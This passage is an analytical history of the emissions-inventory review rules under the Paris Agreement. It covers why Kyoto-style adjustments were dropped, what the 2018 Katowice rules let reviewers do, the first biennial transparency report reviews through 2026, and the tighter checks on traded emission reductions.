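**The Paris Agreement set no binding emissions totals for corrections to enforce.** Under Kyoto, a country whose emissions were adjusted upward by a million tonnes had to surrender a million more emission units. Under Paris, suppose a country has promised to reach 60 million tonnes in 2030 and reports 59 million, but reviewers believe the true figure is 62 million. The country would have missed its target if they were right, which could embarrass the government, but it would owe nothing. Other kinds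 of target weaken the case for correction further. If a country promises to stay 30 per cent below a forecast of 200 million tonnes, it may emit 140 million. Raising the forecast to 210 million would let it emit 7 million tonnes more, over twice the 3 million in dispute in the first example. If the promise is to get half its electricity from renewables, a corrected inventory makes no difference to whether the country meets it.

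The documents fit this explanation well. Reviewers could correct the figures only of countries with binding Kyoto totals, and at Paris itself governments renewed the power where binding totals survived. But it is an inference that negotiators left the power out of Article 13 for this reason. One difficulty is that Paris lets countries trade emission reductions, so a seller's inventory still matters to buyers. The explanation would be much weaker if a record showed that governments had, for some other reason, rejected a proposal to correct the inventories of countries that trade.

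One explanation is that governments would not accept the intrusion on their sovereignty. Article 13 uses the words "sovereignty" and "non-intrusive", and speeches from 2009 clearly show how strongly China felt. This is firm evidence of why developing countries would not have accepted corrections to their own figures, but it explains only by inference why developed countries escaped them. Dozens of sovereign states had lived with the Kyoto power since 2007, and members of the European Union had accepted a stricter version from Brussels. The merged paragraphs in the June 2015 text contain neither "sovereignty" nor "non-intrusive", though options that governments had left unmerged may have. The explanation would be much stronger if, for example, Japan or Australia had told the meeting that outside correction had become intolerable. It would be weaker if China had been content for the rule to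 continue for others, and its negotiating group's calls to ratify Kyoto's second round are slight evidence that it was.

One possible explanation is that the treaty needed a single system that developing countries could join. The rules then had to be mild enough for India, and a rule too strong for India could not apply to Germany. The drafts fit this explanation in outline: the June draft offered either two systems or one, the final text has one, and the Cancún formula for developing countries became the formula for all. Contrary to part of the usual account, developed countries insisted on common rules, while most developing countries had asked for two systems, with the stricter one for rich countries. A special power to correct only developed countries' figures would have undermined the demand for common rules. If this explanation is right, the power disappeared partly because the countries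 subject to it preferred parity with China to keeping it. No document records that motive, and parity did not strictly require dropping the power, since a treaty that offers flexibility to some countries could have imposed an extra check on others. Evidence that developing countries proposed keeping adjustments for developed countries, and that developed countries refused, would be nearly conclusive support for this explanation. The absence of any such proposal from the full text of paragraph 145 would count against it.

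American domestic politics may also explain why the power to correct inventories was dropped. President Obama needed an agreement he could join without the Senate, where a two-thirds majority for a climate treaty was out of reach. On the last day in Paris, American negotiators insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in Article 4.4, which covers developed countries' economy-wide targets, and the final text says "should". Obama accepted the Agreement in September 2016 without a Senate vote. This is good evidence that American politics shaped the legal force of the targets, but its effect on the inventory rules is an inference. The Senate had approved the 1992 Convention, which already required countries to report emissions, so the White House could present Article 13 as a continuation of that duty. It would have been much harder to describe a panel of foreign experts with power to overrule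 the American figure that way.

The American record on review is evidence against treating US domestic politics as a separate reason for dropping the correction power. The United States had pressed for stricter checks than China would accept at Copenhagen, and again in 2012, and it did not object to compulsory reporting and review in the Paris text. Domestic politics probably mattered earlier, by ruling out binding targets. It would be a separate reason if a cable or memoir showed American lawyers objecting to inventory corrections as such.

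## 2016–2018: the Katowice rules on what reviewers may do

Article 13 of the Paris Agreement listed the reviewers' tasks in a few lines and left the procedures to later talks. Those talks ended at Katowice on 15 December 2018, when governments adopted decision 18/CMA.1, published as UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). Xiang Gao of China and Andrew Rakestraw of the United States led the negotiations on transparency, a subject their governments had quarrelled over at Copenhagen nine years earlier.

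The treaty's "non-punitive" requirement all but ruled out financial penalties, but the negotiators could still have told reviewers to judge whether a figure was accurate, to publish their own estimate, or to send a bad report to the compliance committee.

### Harder and softer options

In March 2017, 95 experts from 84 Parties and 11 regional groups met in Bonn for three days to exchange ideas. UNFCCC's *Workshop on the development of modalities, procedures and guidelines* (2017) lists their views without naming who held them. Some wanted reviews at least as often as under the existing arrangements. Others thought developing countries should decide how often and in what format experts reviewed them. Participants also worried about the supply of competent reviewers and short deadlines, which would probably produce late reports and leave governments little time to act on them before the next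 round.

By May 2018 Gao and Rakestraw had collected governments' proposals in a long note, UNFCCC's *Draft elements for APA agenda item 5* (2018), and marked which countries most of them would apply to. In September their *Revised additional tool under item 5 of the agenda* (Gao and Rakestraw, 2018) arranged the proposals as competing texts. The UNFCCC drafts of 6 December 2018 and 7 December 2018 followed in the first week at Katowice. The table lists the main options that would have made review stricter or more lenient.

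| Proposal | When it appears | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harder** | | |
| Reviewers assess the accuracy of the reported data | May and September 2018 | Not among the reviewers' listed tasks |
| The review is "thorough and comprehensive" | May and September 2018 | Dropped |
| Review reports go to the Article 15 committee | May and September 2018 | Left out of the review rules; a separate decision made a weaker link |
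| A developing country must meet agreed criteria to use flexibility | May 2018 | Dropped |
| Only the least developed countries and small island states may use flexibility | 6 December 2018 | Dropped |
| Observers may question a government in the multilateral stage | September and December 2018 | Dropped; observers may watch |
| **Softer** | | |
| Developing countries set the scope of their own review | May 2018 | Dropped |
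| Reviewers make recommendations to a developing country only if it asks | May 2018 | Dropped |
| Developing countries choose whether to take part | September 2018 | Dropped, but the least developed countries and small island states may choose whether to report |
| Review waits until the country decides it has had time to act on earlier advice | September 2018 | Dropped |
| Countries emitting less than 50 million tonnes a year get only a check by the secretariat | December 2018 | Dropped |

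Governments rejected most proposals that would have let a country manage its own review. They also rejected the phrase "thorough and comprehensive", which came from Article 8 of the Kyoto Protocol.

Although reviewers lost the accuracy check, they can still object to an emission factor they think is biased, as long as the objection rests on the IPCC's 2006 guidelines. Every country must use those guidelines and the IPCC's definitions of good inventory practice, which include accuracy. The 6 December draft defined accurate estimates as those that are systematically neither above nor below the true value, as far as anyone can judge.

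### The search for "adjustment"

The word "adjustment" in the Kyoto sense does not occur in the review chapters of the workshop record, the May and September notes, the 7 December draft or the final decision, and neither does the same idea under another name. The strictest proposals would have had reviewers check the accuracy of a number and pass their report to the committee, but all of them would have left the government in control of the number.

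Under decision 18/CMA.1, each country "should" fill gaps in its own inventory with extrapolation, interpolation or surrogate data, following the IPCC's guidance. Kyoto reviewers had used these methods to fill gaps themselves.

Kyoto's rules came up at the Bonn workshop, where Gao's overview of the existing inventory rules cited decision 15/CMP.1. That decision contains the thresholds at which adjustments make a country lose its right to trade emissions. Several developed countries still had Kyoto targets at the time, and the power to correct their emissions figures was in force.

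This silence is better evidence than the bracketed texts of 2015 because the later notes record even proposals on the length of review reports and the languages reviewers should speak. A proposal as large as outside correction would probably have appeared too. Two things weaken the inference. In a footnote to the May note, a group of Parties complained that Gao and Rakestraw had moved their contributions or failed to record them as they were made. And by 2017 the words "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive" were already in the treaty, so a government that missed the old power may have seen no point in asking for it. The drafts suggest that nobody pushed for adjustments at this stage, but they give little sign of why.

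### One rulebook, two rulebooks or two tracks

The wider dispute was over differentiation, the question of how far rich and poor countries should follow different rules. On 7 December, eight days before the end, the draft still offered three designs:

- one set of rules for every country, with flexibility built in for developing countries that needed it;
- two separate documents, one for developed and one for developing countries, built on the existing system;
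- one document with a common core, and two tracks wherever the requirements differed.

One option in the review chapter of the 6 December draft had gone further. It would have kept every country's existing arrangements under the Convention, with regular reviews for developed countries and the milder consultations agreed at Cancún for developing countries. The drafts do not attribute these options to particular countries, but the options match the positions of 2015, when developed countries wanted common rules and most developing countries wanted separate ones.

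Separate documents would have tied a country's duties to its place on a list, whereas a single rulebook with flexibility tied them to need and left open who would judge that need. One bracketed passage in the 6 December draft would have limited flexibility to the least developed countries and small island states. Another would have ended it for all other countries after a set number of reports. Both passages were gone from the text by the following afternoon.

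Under paragraph 6 of the rules annexed to the final decision, a developing country's use of flexibility, meaning a lighter version of a rule, "is to be self-determined". The country must name the provision, briefly explain what capacity it lacks, and estimate when it will be able to follow the full rule. Reviewers may not examine whether the country lacks that capacity, whether it was right to use the flexibility, or whether its estimated date is reasonable.

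The drafts of 6 and 7 December also said that a developing country with enough capacity to follow a provision "shall do so", but the final text omits this. The treaty still reserves flexibility for countries that need it, but nobody has the task of telling a rich state that it does not qualify.

The compromise gave developed countries one text for everyone and let each developing country decide for itself when the more demanding parts of that text would apply to it. The concessions apply only to particular provisions, so they are narrower than two rulebooks would have been. For example, a country that cannot calculate the uncertainty of its estimates may describe it in words for its main sources, but it must still use the 2006 IPCC guidelines. The 7 December draft would have let it use the IPCC's 1996 guidelines instead, but governments dropped that option.

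Reviewers keep one small power: they can apparently point out that a country used a lighter rule without declaring it, because the country must name the provision and explain the constraint. Once the country has made the declaration, the review team must accept it.

### A review from start to finish

The scope of the technical expert review follows Article 13. The team checks a country's inventory, its progress towards its target and, if it is a developed country, its support for others against the rules. It also identifies areas of improvement.

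Reviews can take four formats. In an in-country review, the team travels to the country. In a centralised review, it meets in one place and may examine several countries. In a desk review, the experts work from home. In a simplified review, the secretariat first checks an inventory for completeness and consistency without experts, and the next full review team follows up the secretariat's findings. Simplified reviews apply to inventories that countries submit in the years between their two-yearly reports.

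An in-country review is compulsory for a country's first report and for at least two reports in any ten years, including the one that shows whether the country achieved its target. A developing country that needs flexibility may choose a centralised review instead. Even a compulsory visit takes place "with the consent of" the country, and the decision sets no consequence for refusing. Under Kyoto, if a country refused a visit, reviewers presumed that its figures were wrong.

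| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 14 weeks before the review week | The secretariat agrees the dates with the country |
| At least 10 weeks before | The secretariat appoints the team |
| At least 4 weeks before | The team should send its first questions |
| Within 2 weeks of each request | The country should make every reasonable effort to supply the information (3 weeks with flexibility) |
| End of the review week | The team gives the country its draft areas of improvement |
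| Within 2 months of the review week | The team sends its draft report |
| Up to 1 month later | The country comments (3 months with flexibility) |
| Within 1 month of the comments | The team completes the report, which the secretariat publishes |

If everyone uses all the time allowed, the process takes about seven and a half months, or nine and a half if the country uses the longer period for comments. The limit is 12 months. In the December drafts this ran from the day the country submitted its report, but in the final decision it runs from the start of the review, and the secretariat may spread reviews over the two years between reports. A government may therefore have to write its next report before it has seen the experts' findings on the last one.

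The secretariat chooses each team from a list of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. As under Kyoto, one of the two lead reviewers comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Kyoto also barred experts from reviewing their own country. The May and September notes included this ban, but the final rules on team membership do not, although the secretariat can still follow it when choosing experts.

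The country "shall cooperate" and make every reasonable effort to answer, which is a legal duty but a weak one. If it does not answer, a Paris review team has no Kyoto-style presumption to rely on and can only record that the government did not explain its figure.

### "Recommendations" and "encouragements"

When a review team finds that a country has departed from a provision containing the word "shall", it issues a "recommendation". For any weaker provision, it issues an "encouragement".

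| What the rules ask of a country | Wording | If the country falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines | "shall" | Recommendation |
| Explain any national method or factor it has chosen | "shall" | Recommendation |
| Recalculate earlier years when a method changes | "shall" | Recommendation |
| Use the IPCC's recommended, usually more detailed, method for key categories | "should make every effort" | Encouragement |
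| List the sources it left out and give reasons | "should" | Encouragement |
| Develop its own emission factors | "is encouraged" | Encouragement |

The label therefore has no fixed relation to the size of the error. A country will get a recommendation if it fails to estimate the uncertainty of its total, even though the estimate would not change the total. It may get only an encouragement for using a crude method on its largest source, though a better method might change the total by several per cent.

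Neither label obliges the government to accept the reviewers' view. The government must still follow the underlying rule, but its duty to respond to the review is weak. Each country "should, to the extent possible" report how it is dealing with the areas that reviewers identified, and its plans for improving its reporting are not open to review. Reviewers can still apply some pressure, because lead reviewers must give priority to issues from earlier reports and a team can recommend that the next review take place in the country.

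Paragraph 149 bars reviewers from making political judgements and from questioning a developing country's use of flexibility. They also may not assess whether a country's target is adequate or appropriate, or whether its domestic policies or its support for other countries are adequate. The list does not mention calculating an alternative figure, so a team that wrote "the default factor would give 100 kt" would not clearly be breaking a rule, but the figure would not change any country's emissions accounting.

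### Questions from other governments

After the expert report is published, governments question one another in a process called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. It covers how a country is carrying out and achieving its target, and its efforts on climate finance. The questioners may draw on the inventory and the reviewers' report, so a trading rival or neighbouring state can ask about doubts the experts raised.

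Written questions come first, through an online platform that opens three months before the session. The country must make its best efforts to answer a month before the session, or two weeks before if it uses flexibility. It may leave late questions unanswered or reply that a question is out of scope. The secretariat publishes the questions and answers.

The country then makes a presentation at one of the regular meetings of the Convention's implementation body, and any government may ask questions about it. Registered observers, such as campaign groups, can attend but not speak, and the public can watch online. Within a month, the secretariat publishes a record with the questions, the answers, the presentation, a recording and a summary of the procedure. An option in the September note would have had the implementation body forward conclusions to other Paris bodies, but the final rules do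 not provide for any conclusions.

The text became firmer on one point in the last week. If a country is more than a year late with its report, the secretariat arranges for it to take part in this stage anyway. The 7 December draft required the country's consent for that, but the final decision requires only that the secretariat consult it.

### Consent before the committee can act

The same conference adopted decision 20/CMA.1, on the Implementation and Compliance Committee. The committee takes up a case on its own initiative if a country has failed to submit a mandatory report, but in such cases it may not examine the content of reports. It may act on faults in content only if there are "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the transparency rules and the country consents. It then works from the recommendations in the final review reports and the country's written comments, not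 from encouragements, so a poor method that breaches only a "should" is unlikely to reach the committee.

The decision does not define "significant" or "persistent". Kyoto's rules had numerical limits for both: a gap of more than 7 per cent in one year, or adjustments to the same key source in three years. Definitions would matter only for a country that had agreed to the discussion. The committee can then talk to the government, help it find money or expertise, make recommendations and suggest an action plan.

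A country that files nothing is therefore more exposed than one that files a bad inventory on time, so a government that wants to avoid scrutiny has reason to submit something. This incentive makes sense, since even a poor report gives reviewers and other governments material to question, and the main aim in 2018 was to bring in countries that had rarely reported. But the rules do little about deliberate misstatement, because a government that knows its figures are wrong is the least likely to consent.

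### The cattle figure under the Paris rules

The hypothetical country with 2 million cattle reported 80 kt of methane, using an undocumented emission factor of 40 kg a head. Kyoto reviewers would have raised that total to 112 kt and counted the difference against the country's target.

Under the Katowice rules, the team asks for the source of the 40 kg factor before the review week. The government cannot provide one. Countries may use national factors but "shall transparently explain" them, so at the end of the week the team drafts a recommendation that the government document the factor or replace it with one that the guidelines support. If the cattle are a key category, the team may add an encouragement to use a more detailed method. The government comments, perhaps to say that it plans a herd survey in three years. The secretariat publishes the team's report, and the inventory figure remains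 80 kt.

The government then decides how to respond. If it adopts the default factor of 50 kg, its next inventory will show 100 kt, without the margin Kyoto added for caution. It must also recalculate earlier years in the same way. If the herd size is constant, reported cattle emissions then stay flat, as actual emissions did. Unlike Kyoto's one-sided correction, Paris review treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A country with an undocumented factor of 60 kg would get the same recommendation, even though its error overstates its emissions.

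Suppose the country is a developing one and uses flexibility. Countries must normally rank their sources by size and treat those that together make up 95 per cent of emissions as key categories, but a country using flexibility can stop at 85 per cent. The cattle account for 2.8 per cent of the national total. If larger sources add up to 86 per cent, the cattle are a key category at the 95 per cent threshold but not at the 85 per cent threshold, at least when sources are ranked by size alone. The review team then has no basis for encouraging a better method, and it may not ask whether the country could have managed the full list. Its recommendation to explain the 40 kg still stands.

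If the government ignores the recommendation, the next team can repeat it, other governments can ask why nothing has changed, and the committee can offer to discuss it, though the government can decline. The figure stays at 80 kt until the government changes it.

### Wider coverage and national discretion

In 2019 the international lawyers Lavanya Rajamani and Daniel Bodansky analysed how the Katowice rules balance international prescriptiveness and national discretion. Benoit Mayer, another lawyer, asked that year whether the transparency framework had truly been enhanced, and the answer depends a good deal on the country.

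The new rules are lighter for countries such as Germany and Japan. Their reports used to get a full review every year. Now they get one every second year, and the secretariat checks the reports in the years between. Experts still visit, ask questions and publish a report, but a government that disagrees with them can decline to change its inventory.

The Paris rules are considerably stricter for India or Brazil than the consultations of the 2010s were. Unlike the experts in those consultations, a Paris review team only has to take the country's comments into account, and the team is responsible for the text. It can also make formal recommendations, which the consultations did not produce. The deadline for a first report also became the same, 31 December 2024, for all but the poorest countries and small islands. Two days into the final drafting, governments were still considering a later date,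 or none, for some developing countries.

The objection that flexibility makes these duties meaningless is serious but easy to exaggerate. It is strongest for a middle-income or wealthy developing country that could follow the full rules but prefers not to, because reviewers have to accept its claim that it lacks the capacity. It is weaker for the core of the inventory, because every country must use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines. Claiming flexibility is also mildly embarrassing for a government that wants its country to be seen as a rising economic power, since it must state publicly what it cannot calculate and when it expects to be able to.

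Whether the bargain was a good one depends on why inventories are wrong. If most errors come from small budgets and missing data, advice to many countries should improve the world's figures more than a power to correct a few that already had competent statisticians. If governments misreport on purpose, advice will do little to help, and a public report that they can ignore may not deter them. The Kyoto record does not distinguish between these two causes. On the evidence of 2018, the gain in coverage looks larger than the loss of correction, mainly because the biggest gaps in the world's emissions data were in countries over which Kyoto reviewers had no authority. The balance is less favourable where countries trade emission reductions, because the buyer relies on an inventory that nobody outside the selling country can correct.

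Governments can revisit these procedures in the review due by 2028. They could tighten the deadlines, change some "should" provisions to "shall", or let the committee act without a country's consent. A power to replace a country's figure would be harder to add, because it would have to qualify as "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive" under Article 13, and changing those words would require amending the treaty.

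## 2021–2026: the first reviews under the Paris rules

Before anyone could use the Katowice rules, governments had to agree on reporting tables and a training course for reviewers, which they did at Glasgow in 2021. The secretariat finished the software for the tables only in 2024, the year the first reports were due. According to C2ES, many of those involved thought the late release had slowed the first round.

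### Reports filed and missing

Countries had until 31 December 2024 to file a first biennial transparency report. Almost six months later, Daniele Violetti, a senior UNFCCC official, told a workshop in Bonn that the secretariat had received 103, according to allAfrica's *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability At Sb62*. Developing countries had sent 67 of them, including 15 from least developed countries and small island states, which may report when they choose. The remaining 88 of the 103 reports came from countries that had to file. About 75 of the Agreement's 195 Parties at the time belonged to the two groups with a choice, so roughly 120 owed a report, and some 30 of these had still not filed.

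By October 2026 the count had reached 137, from countries that produce about 85 per cent of emissions. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft political statement for that November's climate conference in Antalya, gives 140. That leaves about 55 Parties without a report. Many of them are probably poor countries or small islands using their discretion, but those groups emit only a few per cent of the world's total, so the missing 15 per cent must include some larger emitters. A few of these, such as Iran, never joined the Agreement. A shortage of grants is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because by June 2025 the Global Environment Facility, which pays for developing countries' reports, had supported 163 reports in 111 countries and still had $92 million to give.

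The United States filed its first report in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement the next month, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. The United States, the world's second-largest emitter, therefore does not have to file a second report, and Paris reviewers have no mandate to examine its figures. In January 2026 Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 Convention, which still requires the United States to submit an emissions inventory until that withdrawal takes effect, a year after formal notice.

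Canada's departure from Kyoto had suggested that a strict system drives out countries that expect to fail it. The American departure from Paris complicates that lesson, because the United States left even though an unfavourable review would have carried no penalty. Trump's complaint was about the cost and fairness of climate policy and had little to do with reviewers, so his decision is poor evidence of how strict a review governments will tolerate. It does show that a lenient review doesn't guarantee that countries will stay.

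### How many reviews, and who pays for them

Expert teams completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, 18 of them in the second half of 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026). More than 300 experts took part. The Antalya draft gives a total of 112 reviews by November 2026 but doesn't separate finished reviews from those still under way. If all were finished, the teams completed 62 in under eleven months, compared with 50 in the previous two years.

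Six weeks before the second reports were due on 31 December 2026, at least 28 countries had filed a first report that no team had reviewed. The Katowice timetable allowed for this. These governments had to write their second report without advice on the first, so reviewers may find the same faults again, and the missed review will delay any corrections by two years.

A lack of qualified people does not seem to be the cause. Violetti said that 1,700 experts had passed the training for Paris reviews by mid-2025, several times as many as the first 50 reviews used. Money and time are scarcer. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) records that the secretariat's plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 depended on extra contributions. At that meeting, held in Bonn on 19 and 20 May 2026, the lead reviewers asked developed countries to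 provide these contributions and to pay for their own experts' participation. They also asked governments to release experts from their ordinary jobs for the whole of a review, including the weeks of writing after the team has gone home.

The reviews of Kyoto inventories had also run short of money, and the Paris system has many more countries to cover. One way to save money is to review several countries together. In May 2026 a team met in Kigali, Rwanda, for the first joint review of a group of least developed countries, and the lead reviewers asked the secretariat to repeat the format for other poor countries and small islands that want it.

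By November 2026, 80 countries had also entered the next stage, in which other governments question them. C2ES treats the sessions at the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, as the end of the first full cycle of reporting, review and questioning. Governments found it hard to agree on how to use the reports collectively. Hindustan Times' *COP30* lists a synthesis of the transparency reports among the four most disputed subjects at Belém. Rich countries wanted it, while developing countries such as India saw the disputed items as a threat to their room to develop. A synthesis doesn't change any country's figures, but putting them side by side was enough to start an argument. The secretariat did produce one in 2026.

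### What reviewers write about a weak or missing estimate

The secretariat collects the problems review teams run into and their most frequent responses, and the lead reviewers turn these into common advice. The second version of this advice, UNFCCC's *Review Guidance for BTR Reviews* (February 2026), is a good guide to how teams handle a doubtful number in a biennial transparency report (BTR).

Its first inventory problem is a country's use of tier 1, the IPCC's simplest method, for one of its most important sources when the IPCC's decision trees call for a more detailed one. The Katowice rules allow this if the country lacks resources and documents the reason. What the review team writes depends on that documentation.

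| What the country has done | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Explained in its inventory document that it lacked resources | An encouragement to make every effort to use a better method |
| Explained this only when the reviewers asked | A recommendation to put the explanation in the document, and the same encouragement |
| Given no explanation | A recommendation to use an appropriate method or to document the reasons for not doing so |

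In all three cases the estimate stays the same. The last row is the strongest response available, and a government can satisfy it with a paragraph of text, without improving the method.

Suppose the government of the invented country with 2 million cattle has now adopted the default factor of 50 kg of methane a head and reports 100 kt. Cattle are a key category, so a tier 1 default is a weak basis for the figure. The government writes that it cannot afford a herd survey, and the review team encourages it to try. A Kyoto team could not have produced a much better estimate, because its own first method for an adjustment was the same tier 1 calculation. If that team had decided that the government's estimate broke the guidelines, it would also have calculated 100 kt and then added the 12 per cent margin. Unlike encouragement, the margin would have given the government a financial reason to commission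 the survey.

The two systems differ more when a country leaves out a source altogether. Suppose the same country, with total emissions of 60 million tonnes, omits its landfills, which emit methane equal to about 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Katowice rules let a country skip a source as insignificant only if its emissions are below 0.05 per cent of the national total or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower. The limit for this country is 30,000 tonnes, so the review team has grounds to recommend that it estimate its landfill emissions. Until the government does so, the published total is about 500,000 tonnes too low, and any comparison of that total with the country's target is off by the same amount.

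A Kyoto team would have listed the landfills as a problem and given the government six weeks to supply an estimate. If none came, the team would have calculated one from population and default waste figures. Including the margin for a source in the 40 per cent uncertainty band, its estimate would have been 560,000 tonnes. The government would have needed one unit for each tonne, which at €10 a unit would have cost €5.6 million for a single year.

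The flexibility provision lets a developing country that declares a lack of capacity omit larger sources, each up to 0.1 per cent of its total emissions, as long as the omitted sources add up to less than 0.2 per cent. For a country that emits 60 million tonnes, the limit for each source is 60,000 tonnes. If Germany had the same total, reviewers would comment if it omitted a 50,000-tonne source, but they would not comment on the same omission by a developing country that had used the provision properly.

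Reviewers can still hold a country to the lighter rule it has chosen. With flexibility, the latest year in an inventory may be three years before the report instead of two. If it is four years before, the team recommends an update, but it may not ask for the two-year standard. The team also makes a recommendation if the country's declaration of flexibility is incomplete. When it gives advice on a provision where the country uses flexibility, it may not add "in the next submission", because the country sets its own timetable. Where flexibility makes a requirement merely encouraged, good practice is for the team to quote the country's own date for improvement, such as 2032, in its report. The team can't judge whether the date is reasonable, but later teams can check whether the government met it.

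Common advice to review teams also settles disputes that have nothing to do with a country's honesty. Nitrous oxide escapes from treated sewage after it reaches rivers and the sea. The IPCC calls these emissions "indirect", and the Katowice rules keep some indirect emissions out of national totals, but the reporting table includes the ones from sewage. A team that read the rules as excluding them might have told one country to remove emissions that its neighbour was counting. Under the guidance, counting them is correct, which makes national inventories modestly more comparable.

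### What the lead reviewers agreed in May 2026

The lead reviewers in Bonn settled eight further questions, the most important of which concerns conditional targets. Many developing countries have two targets, one they will meet on their own and a more ambitious one that depends on foreign money, technology or other conditions. They often leave these conditions vague.

Suppose a country promises to keep its emissions 20 per cent below a forecast by its own efforts, and 40 per cent below it if donors provide $5 billion. The donors say they have paid in full, but the government says it has received $3 billion. Under the conclusions, reviewers must not work out for themselves how far the conditions were met, so they rely on what the government says. If it says the conditions were only partly met, the team does not assess progress towards the 40 per cent target and writes that the target remains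 contingent on the conditions, unless the government asks for an assessment anyway.

This restraint is defensible, because a ruling on whether the money arrived would also be a ruling on the donors, and the Katowice rules forbid reviewers to make political judgements. But a government that has fallen behind can now keep its more ambitious target out of the assessment by declaring the conditions unmet, and the reviewers cannot contradict it. Donors can raise the matter only by asking questions at the next stage or publishing their own figures.

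The reviewers did not fully settle what happens to a target when a country recalculates its inventory, although for forecast-based targets this matters as much as any single emission factor. The country in the earlier example may emit 140 million tonnes because it promised to stay 30 per cent below a forecast of 200 million. Its latest inventory shows 148 million, so it is missing its target. Its statisticians then adopt a better method that lowers every year's figure by 10 million tonnes. The inventory now shows 138 million, and the country seems to have met its target. But if the forecast also falls by 10 million, to 190 million, the limit becomes 133 million and the country is still missing it. Both inventories could be sound. The misleading result, deliberate or not, comes from comparing the new inventory with the old forecast.

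For now, teams are to ask the country whether its methods match those behind the target and, if they don't, to explain the mismatch. An earlier UNFCCC draft of the conclusions covered only forecasts, but the agreed version also covers base years and other reference points. The reviewers asked the secretariat to collect examples before they return to the subject. Kyoto avoided this problem by fixing each country's assigned amount after a review and then not reopening the base year.

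The draft had ten points and the final text has eight, because the reviewers could not agree on two of them in the time they had. One concerned countries that choose their own measures of progress. Under the draft, reviewers would have assessed only the measures that relate to a country's actual targets and only mentioned the others. Otherwise, a country that missed its emissions target could point instead to the number of solar panels it had installed. The other dropped point covered reports that deal with an old target and its successor at once, which will become common as the targets for 2030 give way to those for 2035.

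They also changed the simplified review that developed countries' inventories get between full reports. The 2027 round will focus more on sources marked "NE", for "not estimated", and on changes in those markings, where a source that had quietly disappeared would show up. But it will check whether figures are consistent over time only for the latest five years. A suspicious revision of the figures for 1990, the base year for many developed countries' targets, would not be examined until the next full review.

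The two co-chairs of the Implementation and Compliance Committee joined the meeting to discuss when a bad inventory should come before the committee. The reviewers agreed to use their own recommendations to help the committee find criteria for the "significant and persistent inconsistencies" that it may take up with a country's consent. The draft used the word "issues", but the final text returned to "inconsistencies", the word in the 2018 decision, which ties the committee more closely to breaches of the reporting rules.

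"Persistent" should be fairly easy to define, because the committee could count how often teams repeat a recommendation. The first repetitions will appear when experts review the second reports, in 2027 and 2028. "Significant" is harder to define. Under Kyoto, the measure was the percentage by which an adjustment raised a country's total, which could be worked out because the review team had calculated its own figure. A Paris team has no duty to estimate the size of an error, so the committee may be unable to tell from its report whether a fault is 10,000 tonnes or 10 million. If the committee asked for an order of magnitude, teams would have a reason to supply one.

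### Tighter checks where countries trade

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets countries trade emission reductions, either directly or through a UN-supervised market. Both kinds of trade are checked more closely than ordinary inventories.

Decision 2/CMA.3, which governments adopted at Glasgow, provides a separate expert review for direct trades and a check by the secretariat. Each year, countries report the amounts they trade, and the secretariat compares the entries and notifies the governments if they do not match. The expert team can recommend how to resolve the discrepancy, and its report goes to the team that reviews the country's biennial transparency report.

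Both parties to a trade report it, so outsiders can find an error without judging either country's emission factors. Suppose a seller emits 59 million tonnes and records the sale of 1 million tonnes of reductions. It adds the sale to its balance, which becomes 60 million. The buyer emits 100 million tonnes but records a purchase of 1.2 million, so its balance is 98.8 million. Together the two countries emitted 159 million tonnes but account for only 158.8 million, and comparing their reports reveals the missing 200,000 tonnes. Outsiders can't check a country's cattle methane this way, because nobody outside the country has a second count.

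Governments agreed on the electronic format for these entries at Baku in 2024. According to C2ES, the format will feed a central platform that automatically generates the trading data for a country's next report, which should prevent many copying errors. Governments adopted more guidance on direct trades at Belém in 2025, in a decision listed in a UNFCCC report on the conference.

Even so, neither the secretariat nor the expert team can correct an entry, and matching entries can still be wrong. If the seller's inventory leaves out 2 million tonnes from its landfills, or the project behind the sale never cut emissions, both countries may still record the same 1 million tonnes and pass the check.

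In the UN-supervised market, by contrast, a Supervisory Body can refuse to accept a number. It sets the rules for issuing credits to projects, and those rules lean towards caution where the size of a reduction is uncertain. In October 2026, according to UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules*, which relays reporting by Climate Home News, the body required developers of clean-cookstove projects to set some credits aside in case the forests they claim to protect burn or are cut down. Developers, corporate buyers, some environmental groups and the UN Environment Programme asked for an exemption, and the body refused.

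This is the Paris system's closest equivalent to Kyoto's conservativeness factor, and it has provoked a similar complaint. Under a draft decision at Antalya, the Supervisory Body would assess the combined effect of its cautious assumptions, to prevent an "excessive accumulation of conservative adjustments". China, India and Saudi Arabia, which belong to the same negotiating group, had raised the concern, as had least developed and landlocked countries. The EU, Switzerland and Senegal opposed lowering the standards.

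The complaint has some mathematical basis. Kyoto's single margin left about a one-in-four chance of erring in the country's favour. Suppose a project's credits depend on three uncertain quantities multiplied together, such as the number of stoves, the wood each one saves and the carbon in the wood. If the rules use the cautious 25th percentile of each, and the three errors are independent, equally large and log-normal, the result falls at about the 12th percentile of the true saving. The chance of crediting too much is then about one in eight instead of one in four, and an honest developer loses more income than any single rule was meant to take away.

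But a 2024 study in *Nature Sustainability* found that cookstove projects may have received about ten times as many credits as they deserved. If a project that saves 10,000 tonnes claims 100,000, three successive discounts of 10 per cent reduce the claim to 72,900, still about seven times the true saving. Such discounts suit random error, but cookstove credits appear to be biased upward, and correcting that requires better measurement of how people use the stoves.

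These checks bear on the explanation that the Paris Agreement dropped corrections because it had no binding emissions totals to protect. Governments have again accepted closer outside control where emissions reductions can be sold, and in the UN market a body can withhold credits over a seller's objection. But this control applies only to the traded amounts. The seller's national inventory, which also affects the value of a direct trade, receives the same recommendations and encouragements as any other country's.

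### Antalya and the revision due by 2028

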